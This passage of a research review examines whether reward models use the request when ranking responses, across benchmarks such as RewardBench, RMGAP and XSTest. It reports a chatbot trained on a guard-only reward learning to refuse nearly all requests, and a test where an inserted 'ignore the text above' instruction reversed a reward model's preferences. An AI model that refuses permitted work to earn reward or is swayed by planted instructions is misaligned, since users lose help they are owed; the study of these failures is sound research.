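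Some of the differences come from the training settings and the unit of measurement. The researchers tuned the settings separately for ratings and for Bradley-Terry training. When they trained the larger rating model with the Bradley-Terry settings, its penalty fell from 2.75 to 2.40. Penalties are also measured in standard deviations, and the Bradley-Terry scores varied more between requests, so the same penalty looks smaller. Measured against the spread among responses to the same request, the difference between the two larger models shrinks from 0.75 to roughly 0.4.

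A model's accuracy on ordinary pairs barely predicts its penalty. The six larger models are all 74 to 77% accurate, but their penalties range from 1.95 to 2.91. One would expect this if relevance cancels out of most comparisons between two answers to the same request.

Among released models, the type of training is a poor predictor of the penalty. Three of the six larger models learned from pairwise preferences, and they include Tulu, with a penalty of 1.1, and the Skywork Llama model, with a penalty of 3.6. The other three learned from ratings and have penalties between 3.3 and 3.7.

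A larger penalty also doesn't make a model better at selecting data. When *Poolwise* compared nine models by the human ratings of the responses they selected from many requests, the model with the largest penalty was not the best. The difference was less than 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

### An unrelated request is an easy case

A reward model can reject an unrelated request by doing little more than comparing topics, so high accuracy with random requests is no evidence that its ranking of responses depends on the request. Using related tasks only partly fixes this, because the response doesn't fulfill those either.

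*Poolwise* came closer with two narrower changes, each tested on 170 to 199 single-turn requests. One replaced the request with a sub-question covering only part of the original, and the other with a broader question that includes the original. If the original is "How do vaccines work?", a sub-question might be "What is an antibody?" and a broader question might be "How do vaccines work, and how long does protection last?"

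Scores fell by 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations when a sub-question replaced the original request, and by 0.7 to 1.2 when a broader question did. These drops were about 20 to 40% as large as the drop for a random request in five of the six models, and about half as large in Tulu. Responses scored higher under the original request than under the sub-question in 69 to 79% of cases, and higher than under the broader question in 90 to 95%. Chance would be 50% if each response had only one alternative of each kind.

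These results show that the models can detect more than a change of topic. An answer to the original question is incomplete as an answer to the broader one, and the models usually score it lower. But the test only compares the same response's scores under different requests. If a request becomes narrower, a short answer's score should rise relative to a long one's, and a fall in the average score doesn't show whether this happened.

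Comparing a response with itself also makes the test easier because length, style and quality are the same under both requests. Even a weak signal of relevance can therefore determine which score is higher. When a reward model compares two different responses, other differences between them also affect the scores and can outweigh that signal.

The benchmark in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) includes 226 pairs in which one response answers the request and the other answers a related but different one. Eight reward models chose the right response in 47 to 92% of these pairs. Four of the eight scored below 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

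Both studies tested the smallest Skywork model. In *Poolwise*, it scored 99% of responses higher under the true request than under four random ones, and 94% higher than under three related ones. In *HARVE*, it preferred the response that answered the request in only 52% of pairs. Those pairs come from a collection of misleading cases, so the model's accuracy with ordinary off-topic answers is probably higher. Even so, a model that detects mismatches almost perfectly can still prefer a response that doesn't answer the request.

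An experiment in the same paper supports the idea that other features outweigh relevance. Liu and colleagues edited only the linear head of each model, removing the parts that responded to certain other faults, such as invented authority or missing caveats. They used no off-topic examples to make the edit. The small Skywork model's accuracy on the off-topic pairs rose from 52% to 69%, and RM-Mistral's rose from 47% to 65%. Since the edit left the internal state unchanged, that state in these two models must already have contained information that distinguished the right response in many of the pairs they had got wrong. The other six models changed less, from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 3, so the same explanation may not apply to all of them.

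## What reward model benchmarks show about instructions and refusals

Each item in a reward model benchmark has a request, a good response and one or more bad ones, and the model is right if it scores the good response highest. High accuracy doesn't prove that the model judges responses by the request, because each set of responses appears with only one request. A model that ignores the request can also do well if the good responses look better even without it.

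Reward models probably do use the request in much of RewardBench, a benchmark from 2024. In 100 of its 358 ordinary chat pairs, the good response comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the bad one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Lambert and colleagues tried to ensure that the good response was no longer than the bad one, so a model couldn't succeed by counting words, but it could still succeed by noticing which answer is clearer or more complete. Several models scored above 95% on these pairs.

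The mathematics pairs contain an even simpler clue. Every correct solution has its final answer in a box, while every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025, *reWordBench*). A scorer that ignored the request and looked only for the box would get all 447 pairs right. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The box-finding scorer would have fallen to 0%, so the reward models also judged the solutions, but their original scores overstated how well they did so.

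A reward model's accuracy therefore shows use of the request only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy, on the same items, of a scorer that can't see the request. RewardBench and its successors compare models with random guessing instead. For the parts designed to be hard, though, the accuracy of a request-blind scorer can be roughly estimated.

### Good-looking answers to a different request

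RewardBench includes 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, an earlier dataset for testing judges of instruction-following. In most of them, the bad response is a polished answer to a slightly different request. The "Neighbor" pairs use an existing request for this, and the "GPTInst" pairs use one written by GPT-4.

In one RewardBench item, the user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. The good response is "Dolphin and shark." and the bad one is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Both are true and on topic, and the second is a full sentence with more information. It is worse only because it names three animals when the user asked for two. If the user had asked what animals live in the ocean, the second response would probably be better, so the correct ranking depends on the request.

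The table shows percent accuracy for five models from 2023 and 2024. Guessing would get 50%. LLMBar's "Natural" pairs are ordinary comparisons without the deliberate trap.

| Model | Ordinary chat | LLMBar Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 96.9 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| Starling 34B | 96.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 |
| Starling 7B | 98.0 | 80.0 | 31.3 | 23.9 |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 95.8 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 17.4 |
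| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 57.3 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 |

Starling 34B and ArmoRM have the same accuracy on ordinary chat, but Starling chose the wrong response in more than two thirds of the Neighbor pairs. A scorer that ignored the request and favored polished answers would show the same pattern. Starling may instead have detected the mismatch between request and response but given it too little weight. Either way, its 96.9% accuracy on ordinary chat is not evidence that it follows instructions.

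High accuracy on the adversarial pairs alone doesn't show that a reward model uses the request either. If the worse response usually looks more polished, a model that penalizes polish will do well without using the request. This may partly explain why Qwen was the most accurate on Neighbor pairs but barely beat guessing on ordinary chat. ArmoRM's results are more convincing because it did well on both kinds of pair, which a fixed preference for or against polish would not produce.

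RewardBench soon became less useful for comparing the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the reward models for training.

### Four responses instead of two

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made guessing less rewarding by pairing each good response with three bad ones, which lowers chance accuracy from 50% to 25%. About 70% of the requests are previously unreleased messages from real users. Four of its six subsets are relevant here:

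- **Precise Instruction Following:** Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each request, such as to answer without the letter u. One response satisfies it and three don't, as checked by a program.
- **Focus:** One response answers the user's request, and three answer versions of it that a language model has slightly changed.
- **Safety:** One response declines a request and three comply with it.
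- **Ties:** The request has several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the right answers should get similar scores.

The table gives the scores of two trained reward models and one generative judge.

| Subset | Items | Chance | Skywork V2 8B | URM 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 25% | 66.3 | 45.0 | 61.9 |
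| Focus | 495 | 25% | 98.4 | 97.6 | 80.5 |
| Safety | 450 | 25% | 96.7 | 91.8 | 88.1 |
| Ties | 102 | varies | 81.2 | 76.5 | 81.1 |

These scores are from 2025, and the best systems of late 2026 are probably better. Skywork V2 8B had the highest average of the models Malik and colleagues list.

The Focus results are strong evidence that reward models detect whether a response is relevant to the request. In one item, the user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The bad responses are competent answers about the effects on international relations, the environmental damage and the shift in American public opinion. A scorer that couldn't see the request would have little basis for picking the right response, so it should score near 25%. It could do better if answers to real users' requests differ in style from answers to the rewritten ones, and a response-only baseline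 would show whether this happens. Reward models did far worse on the off-topic pairs in *HARVE*, which come from a collection of misleading cases. They seem to rank responses reliably by relevance when the responses are otherwise about equally good.

A reward model also needs the request to do well on Ties, although Ties has a different purpose. "Orange" is a good answer to a question about the rainbow and "pink" is a bad one, but the words alone don't show this. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, a random order would put all the right ones first only once in 120 attempts on average. The published score also includes a measure of the gaps between the answers' scores, so 81.2 doesn't mean that the model got 81.2% of the items right.

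Precise Instruction Following comes closest to testing conditional ranking. In one item, the user asks about the root meaning of "politics" and wants an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses in an item come from the same language model, so they are similar in general quality, and all are on topic. A request-blind scorer should therefore again get about 25%, unless it rewards signs that a response is following some rule. An emoji after every sentence suggests such a rule much more clearly than the absence of the letter u does.

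Skywork's 66.3% is well above this, so the model almost certainly uses some of these constraints. It still fails on about a third of the items, but it may take the constraint into account in those cases too. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which may make it hard to check that a response contains no u.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and their results show that models can get better at rejecting answers to the wrong question (Focus) without getting better at checking constraints (Precise Instruction Following). They trained five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. Focus accuracy was 7 to 22 points higher with Skywork than with Tulu for every base model. Precise Instruction Following changed by between −7 and +6 points, with no clear direction, and with 160 items differences of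 this size could easily be chance.

Accuracy on Focus was also a relatively weak predictor of how well a reward model selected answers in best-of-16 sampling on standard tests. Malik and colleagues explain that those tests don't measure the skill that Focus measures.

### Several requirements at once

Real requests often come with several constraints, some of them from an earlier turn or the operator's system instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) covers these cases with 842 requests, which have an average of 5.4 constraints and about seven responses each. People checked whether each response met each constraint, except where a program could do so.

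One response counts as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other does and at least one more. The benchmark doesn't rank two responses if one meets the word limit but has the wrong tone and the other has the right tone but is too long. Wen and colleagues took all the responses to a request from the same language model and removed pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality, so a scorer that can't see the request has few clues about which response is better.

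The table shows Kendall's rank correlation for three general language models used as judges and three dedicated reward models. The correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.5 means a judge orders 75% of the pairs correctly.

| Judge | Single turn | Several turns | System instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
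| GPT-5-mini | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| RRM-32B (generative) | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

No dedicated reward model had an average above 0.14. With system instructions, Skywork's correlation of 0.04 means it ranked about 52% of pairs correctly, which is almost indistinguishable from a scorer that never sees the request. On the Precise Instruction Following items in *RewardBench 2*, the same model put the right response above all three others 66% of the time, so its pairwise accuracy there is at least 66%. Those items are easier because the constraint is at the end of the user's message, a program can check it, and only the good response satisfies it.

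Wen and colleagues also gave the general language models a checklist of the constraints and asked about each one, which helps separate failing to find a requirement from failing to check it. The checklist raised GLM-4.6's correlation for system instructions from 0.19 to 0.41, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.21 to 0.42, making system instructions about as easy to judge as single-turn requests. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the relevant requirements in a long request, although in the checklist version the models also scored each response separately instead of comparing two.

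Judges still struggle to check constraints even when given the list. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.61, compared with 0.76 for people, and all the judges were much worse at recognizing broken constraints than satisfied ones. They trailed people most on constraints about style or the situation the response should suit. In some short conversations, they also failed to give system instructions priority over the user's message.

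The scalar reward models couldn't use a checklist, so either problem could explain their low scores. Most of them are also older and smaller than the best general models, but developers use models like these to train chatbots. Wen and colleagues consider LLMBar and *RewardBench 2* close to saturated for current judges. A high score on the older benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model handles an operator's instructions.

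### The same refusal, right and wrong

Refusals are a good test of whether a reward model uses the request, because the same refusal can be right for one request and wrong for another. "I can't help with that" is a good response to someone who wants to build a bomb and a bad one to someone who wants to know how to kill a frozen computer program.

The Safety subset of *RewardBench 2* can't test whether reward models use the request, because the correct response in every item is the one that doesn't comply. A model that ignored the request and always preferred refusals would score close to 100%. Skywork's score of 96.7% therefore shows that it favours refusals of problematic requests, but not that it would favour an answer to a harmless one.

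RewardBench uses XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that contain alarming words. The refusal should win in 154 response pairs and the answer in 250. If a scorer prefers refusals at the same rate whatever the request, its accuracies on the two sets add to 100%. For instance, a scorer that prefers refusals 80% of the time gets 80% on harmful requests and 20% on harmless ones. The last column of the table shows by how many points the sum exceeds 100.

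| Model (2024 or earlier) | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Excess over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 34B | 97.4% | 93.6% | 91 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 100.0% | 87.2% | 87 |
| UltraRM 13B | 66.2% | 94.8% | 61 |
| Zephyr Gemma 7B | 51.3% | 92.4% | 44 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 80.5% | 41.6% | 22 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 87.0% | 16.8% | 4 |

The smallest Qwen model preferred the refusal in 87% of the harmful cases and 83% of the harmless ones, so the type of request made little difference. UltraRM and Zephyr Gemma tend to prefer responses that comply. In a separate set of 100 dangerous requests, UltraRM preferred the refusal only 18% of the time. Lambert and colleagues think models like these learned to reward helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

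Starling and ArmoRM distinguish the two kinds of request very well, but this doesn't prove that they read the request. The response that complies usually reveals whether the request was harmful. A request-blind scorer could give 2 points for harmless help, 1 point for a refusal and 0 points for dangerous instructions. It would then prefer the refusal to bomb-making instructions and the explanation of how to stop a program to a refusal, and get both kinds of pair right. (Starling, which did best here, also did badly on the Neighbor pairs, where the responses don't give the answer away.)

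A stricter test would use requests for which the compliant answer looks equally innocent whether the request is benign or malicious. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 45 suitable queries in *Let Them Down Easy!*, each paired with a benign and a malicious motive. One asks for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted coffee-table book or to rework them into something offensive. The list of jokes could be the same for both, so a judge would have to use the motive to decide whether to prefer the list to a refusal.

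Labels from ordinary users might not teach a reward model this distinction. In a study with 480 participants, Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred full compliance even when they had been assigned a malicious motive. The type of refusal they liked best was partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information without actionable details. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, but six reward models undervalued it. Pairs that contain only a refusal and a full answer, like those in XSTest, can't show how a reward model scores partial compliance.

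Some judging set-ups tell the judge in advance whether a response should be a refusal. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses separate instructions for the two XSTest sets. The instructions for harmful requests require a refusal, and those for harmless requests tell the judge to penalize unnecessary refusals. A judge with these instructions only has to recognize a refusal, which it can do from the response alone, so high accuracy wouldn't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

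Developers can make the same decision for a reward model during training. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts is the average of a score from Skywork V2 8B and GPT-5-mini's rating of how severely the response refuses. The researchers already know these prompts are harmless, so the rating can depend on the response alone and still discourage the chatbot from refusing harmless requests.

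### A reward that a refusal can maximize

A chatbot that refuses everything might seem to result from a reward that ignores requests. An experiment by Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, shows that this doesn't follow. They studied chatbots paired with a guard model, a classifier that estimates the probability $t$ that a response is unsafe and blocks it if $t$ is above 0.5. Guards make most of their mistakes near that threshold, so Ball and Haupt rewarded the chatbot for staying away from it:

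$$R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) - 0.5|,$$

where $u$ is the score from a Skywork reward model. In one variant they left out $u$ and trained on the guard's signal alone. The table shows how helpful the chatbots were on harmless requests, as rated by GPT-4.1 from 1 (no value, such as an outright refusal) to 4 (a full answer).

| Chatbot | Before training | Guard signal only | Guard and reward model |
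|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.14 | 1.24 | 2.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.55 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.46 | 3.52 | 3.57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.60 |

With the guard's signal alone, the smallest model learned to refuse almost every request, which made it nearly useless. Its average harmfulness fell from 0.27 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The formula explains why this could happen. A polite refusal is clearly safe, so $t$ is near 0 and the reward is near its maximum of 0.5. A good explanation of vaccines is also clearly safe and earns about the same reward. Even a guard that interpreted every request correctly would score the two equally, because it measures only safety. The collapse is therefore evidence that the reward omits helpfulness, not that it ignores the request. Adding the Skywork score, which does reward helpfulness, prevented most of the damage.

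The formula doesn't explain why only the smallest model collapsed. Ball and Haupt think it lacked the capacity to optimize the reward better. About 60% of the training prompts were harmful or attempts to get around safety rules, and refusing is an easy way to earn a high reward on these. A larger model may be better at refusing only the prompts it should refuse. But size isn't the only factor. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7B model with a weaker guard, ShieldGemma-2B, its average helpfulness over all prompts fell from 2.99 to 2.10. The middle-sized models' apparent gains also depend on the judge, since Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the 7B and 9B models as less helpful overall after training on the guard's signal alone.

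A reward model that favours refusals for both harmful and harmless requests, such as the small Qwen model in the XSTest table, may fail to tell the two kinds of request apart, or it may tell them apart but give too little weight to helping. A test that records only which response wins can't show which explanation is correct.

Ball and Haupt also tried a reward that uses the request explicitly. A classifier judged whether each prompt was safe. The reward favoured safer responses to safe prompts and more clearly unsafe responses to unsafe prompts, so that the guard could block them more easily. With this reward, helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 points for all four models, and harmfulness rose for three of them. The chatbots gave more explicit answers to dangerous requests, and the guard didn't catch them all.

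### Changes to the request that should not matter

Reward models' scores can also depend on a request's wording or formatting rather than its meaning. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing RewardBench items in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, such as adding typos, paraphrasing the text or putting it in quotation marks. The scalar reward model that did best of seven on the original items was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes.

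Most of these changes affect the responses as well as the request. In the paraphrase test, a language model rewords the request and both responses. A request to name two species becomes a request to identify two species that inhabit the sea, and "Dolphin and shark" becomes "Shark and dolphin". Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the ordinary way, and paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of item. It is unclear how much of this drop came from rewording the request. In *Poolwise*, rewording only the request moved scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, which would reverse a preference only when the two responses already had similar scores.

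A more revealing test changes only the request. Before the original request, Wu and colleagues added the good response in quotation marks and then an instruction to ignore the text above. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 28.2%, so its preference must have reversed in at least 57% of the pairs.

A scorer that ignored the request would have kept its accuracy of 85.5%. The fall therefore shows that the reward model's preferences can depend on the request, and also that it handled this one incorrectly. It may have learned to penalize responses that repeat the user's text, or it may have taken the instruction to ignore the quoted words as applying to the response that contained them. Either way, a large change in ranking after a change in the request shows understanding only if the ranking changes in the right direction.

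Wu and colleagues made reward models more stable by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of the response $y$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term, which penalizes the model for scoring the two versions differently. The method never paraphrases the request $x$, but it also helped when only the request changed. With $\alpha = 10$, accuracy in the quoted-response test rose from 28.2% to 65.8%. Paraphrasing requests worked less well in preliminary experiments.

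The method lowered accuracy on the original items in the Chat Hard section, which contains the LLMBar pairs, from 70.6% to 66.4%, but raised it on the altered versions of those items from 54.1% to 57.7%. When Wu and colleagues used the new model to pick the best of 64 responses or to select training examples, language models acting as judges chose the results over those from the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of cases.

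Stability can't be the only goal, because a model could become more stable by using the request less. This could explain the lower accuracy on the original Chat Hard items, but accuracy also fell in the other three sections, so a general loss of precision is at least as likely. A test to distinguish these explanations would need to include changes to the request that should reverse the preference as well as changes that should not affect it.

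## The same responses under requests that call for different answers

*RMGAP*, the benchmark with the four explanations of armed robbery, contains 1,097 sets of four responses. Each response has its own request, for which it should be the best of the four, and each request comes in three wordings. A good reward model would rank a different response first for each of the four requests, but keep the same ranking when only the wording changes.

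The researchers took questions about general topics, writing, reasoning and safety from existing datasets. For each question they picked four styles, each defined by one of five levels of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two of the four styles had to differ by at least 8 steps in total, out of a possible 20. Language models wrote a response in each style. A language model then read all four responses and, for each one, wrote a request from a user whose situation only that response would suit. The researchers told it not to name the style openly, but some requests come close, such as one for "just the basics, no legal jargon".

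### What a request-blind scorer would get

A scorer that ignores the request always prefers the same response in a pair, so it is right under exactly one of the two requests and its accuracy is 50%. When it has to pick the best of four responses, its accuracy is 25%. Ties can only lower these figures, because *RMGAP* counts them as errors.

Accuracy above 50% therefore has a precise meaning. Let $c$ be the share of response pairs for which a model is right under both requests, and $w$ the share for which it is wrong under both. For the remaining pairs, it prefers the same response both times and is right once. Its accuracy is

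$$a = c + \frac{1 - c - w}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - w}{2},$$

so $c - w = 2a - 1$. The highest pair accuracy among the 24 models was 69.97%, which means that this model's correct reversals outnumbered its wrong ones by about 40% of all pairs. If it never reversed a preference in the wrong direction, it reversed 40% of them correctly and stuck with one response in the other 60%. If it reversed every preference, 70% of the reversals were correct. *RMGAP* doesn't report the two shares separately, so the share of correct reversals could be anywhere from 40 to 70%.

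### Results for 24 models

The table compares the best scalar reward model with several generative judges. The last column shows how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a request.

| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same order in all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-blind scorer | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B (scalar) | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
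| Qwen3 235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, rating one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, rating one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best models clearly use the request to some extent when they rank responses, but they pick the wrong response out of four about half the time. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters does as well as a general language model almost 30 times its size.

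The judges might do better with different instructions. *RMGAP* asks judges that rate or rank responses whether each one "directly and comprehensively" addresses the query, which does little to encourage them to prefer a terse answer when the user wants one. Judges that rate one response at a time use whole numbers from 1 to 10, so they probably produce many ties. Ties would explain why a small Llama judge got only 30% of pairs right, far below the request-blind baseline. Judges that rank all four responses at once receive them in random order each time, so some of their inconsistency may come from the order rather than the wording of the request.

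A scorer that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent, so high consistency isn't necessarily good. *RMGAP* tested two language models trained with DPO, using their implicit rewards. They were 56% and 59% consistent, about the same as the Skywork model, but only 54% and 55% accurate on pairs. Their correct reversals outnumbered their wrong ones by only about 10% of pairs. One of them shares its base model with Tulu 3, a scalar reward model that got 63% of pairs right.

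Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignores the request. RM-Mistral-7B got 50.0% of pairs and 25.2% of best-of-four choices right, almost exactly what a scorer that never saw the request would get. But one of the eight scalar models, probably this one, ranked the responses in the same order across wordings in only 0.6% of cases. Random rankings would do so in 0.2% of cases, so its scores look more like noise than a fixed preference. A technical fault in the test could have caused this.

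The Skywork model was most accurate on safety and general chat (73% of pairs each), followed by writing (68%) and reasoning (66%). *RMGAP* suggests that mathematical derivations and explanations of code leave less room for differences in style. The safety questions are all harmless, and the researchers removed any set that contained a refusal, so the safety score doesn't measure whether the model can tell when a refusal is appropriate.

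### How often would people agree with the labels?

Language models wrote the requests and responses, and other language models checked that each request favoured the intended response. People inspected a random 20% of the sets, but *RMGAP* doesn't report how often they would have chosen the intended response. This makes an accuracy of 70% hard to interpret, because it is less impressive if people would nearly always agree with the labels than if they would often disagree.

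In the armed robbery example, a user preparing legal documents asks for a precise definition, and the intended response is two sentences long. A lawyer might reasonably prefer another response in the set, which is longer but lists the elements of the offence. Such disagreement with the labels affects how to interpret a model's accuracy. An accuracy of 70% would be more than halfway from the request-blind baseline to human performance if people agreed with the labels in 85% of comparisons, but less than halfway if they agreed in 97%.

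The method could also make parts of the test too easy. The language model wrote each request just after reading the response that the request was meant to favour, so the two may share vocabulary. A reward model could then pick the right response by matching words, which uses the request only superficially.

### Stated criteria and implied ones

An earlier reversal test does include a human comparison. For *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses, each with two contexts that call for opposite preferences. In one example, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. Each context is written both as a short criterion, such as that the essay should consider the economic impact on the food industry, and as a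 scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

The table shows how often models chose the intended response. UltraRM and the first Mistral model are ordinary reward models. Pitis and colleagues trained the second Mistral model on about 34,000 examples, including other pairs of this kind.

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 52% | 88% | 77% |
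| Mistral reward model 7B | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B with added training | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| People (100 examples) | | 97% | 95% |

Ordinary reward models can therefore adjust their rankings to the request when it states the criterion, but they do worse when they have to infer it. The Mistral reward model scored 10 points below people when the request gave a criterion and 20 points below when it described a scenario. *RMGAP*'s requests also tend to describe situations, and its best result, 70%, is closer to the scenario results.

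Pitis and colleagues made the right choice easy to identify once the context is known, so that few labels would be wrong. The two pizza essays differ in content as well as style, and a model could choose correctly by matching an essay about sales to a request about economics. The 87% is therefore probably too high for subtler preferences. The extra training raised accuracy above the human figure, which suggests that the model partly learned patterns specific to GPT-4 Turbo.

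The benefit of that training carried over to other data. Pitis and colleagues also tested the models on Multifaceted Bench, where the same user message appears with different system instructions. The ordinary Mistral model chose the right response 68% of the time and the retrained one 79%. Without the system instructions, both scored about 50%. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, reward models scored close to chance when system instructions mattered, but the responses there usually differed on only a few of the constraints in a long request.

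Context had a weaker effect when it conflicted with general quality. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction saying that the user wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would agree with the original human preferences much less than half the time. Agreement fell from 72% to 39% for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 78% to 65% for the Mistral reward model. So a reward model may choose between two good essays according to the user's needs but largely ignore an explicit instruction to prefer a bad response.

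### Telling the reward model what to value

Developers can also state their standard directly. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (*RewardAnything*, 2025) trained a generative reward model to judge responses by any principle written in plain language, such as favouring concise answers without jargon. They tested it on 50 principles that were not in its training data. For each combination of a principle and a request, ten language models wrote responses meant to follow the principle, and four language models ranked them. Two people then checked each ranking, and the test includes only those that both accepted.

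RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, about the same as GPT-4.1 (82.5%). Three scalar reward models got between 63.0% and 71.4%. These figures are higher than those from *RMGAP*, but 50% is the wrong baseline for them, because Yu and colleagues' model still got 67.4% right when they removed the principles from both training and testing. Each set of responses appears under only one principle, and some of the responses are probably better by almost any standard.

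The principle therefore adds about 14 points to RewardAnything's score, but the scalar models' results are weak evidence that those models used it. A stricter test would have the models rank the same responses under two conflicting principles.

A written principle can still be useful. Yu and colleagues trained a chatbot on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as the only source of rewards. They used a single principle instead of preference labels. It was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing harmless requests. After training, the chatbot refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before. It still refused most harmful ones, and it offered an alternative more often when it did.

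### User profiles and cultures

Most users don't write down a principle, so a reward model has to work out what they want and then apply it. Pitis and colleagues separate the errors from these two steps. Suppose the user's situation is $c$ and the model guesses that it is $\hat{c}$. If $\Delta$ is the true gap in value between two responses and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the model's reward gap, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|.$$

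The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the situation. The second is the effect of inferring the wrong situation. For example, a user may want a short answer, with a true gap of −2 between the long answer and the short one. The model would give a gap of −1.5 if it were given this information, but it infers that the user wants detail and gives +1. The wrong inference accounts for 2.5 of the total error of 3.

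*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 2,830 questions from users whose earlier posts were available. Each question has one response written to meet a list of that user's needs and another written not to meet them. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right response 72 to 76% of the time without information about the user, and 98 to 99% of the time with the list of needs. The list was also part of the instructions for writing the responses, so the second result partly measures whether a model can match a response to the instructions used to write it.

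Each pair of responses in the benchmark has only one user, so the benchmark is not a reversal test. Ma and colleagues' own human ratings also suggest that the two responses differ in more than how well they suit that user, although the paper argues otherwise. On a scale from 1 to 5, the right responses averaged between 4.9 and 5.0 for helpfulness and the wrong ones between 4.3 and 4.6. A simple classifier given only how often each response used words like "the" and "of" was 61 to 65% accurate, not far below the 67 to 72% of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model. Accuracy around 70% may therefore reflect little knowledge of individual users.

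Giving general reward models the user's earlier posts made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the models having been trained only on requests and responses. They got better results by training another model to turn the posts into a list of the user's probable needs. They also trained reward models with and without user profiles, using five methods in each of three subject areas. Profiles improved accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and subject area when the base model had 8 billion parameters, but in only 5 when it had 3 billion.

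Some changes in preference may come merely from the presence of a profile. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared responses that a chatbot had written with and without a user's profile. The evaluator preferred the response written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile, and in 54.8% when it could. Scrambling the profile reduced this 7.7-point shift by 57%, so roughly 4 points came from information about that user, and the other 3 would have occurred with the scrambled profile too.

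Training on personalized responses can also teach a reward model to prefer responses that look personalized, no matter who the user is. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) built 10,000 training pairs in which the winner was written with the user's profile and the loser without it. A reward model could do well on these pairs with that preference alone. Pairs in which each response suits a different user would prevent this.

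Studies of culture also tend to lack a reversal test. *CRISP* (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on preferences about appropriate behaviour in particular cultural settings. In best-of-N selection on two cultural benchmarks, both models chose better answers than much larger general reward models did. This shows that the training helped, but it doesn't show whether the models would reverse their ranking of the same two pieces of advice if the culture changed.

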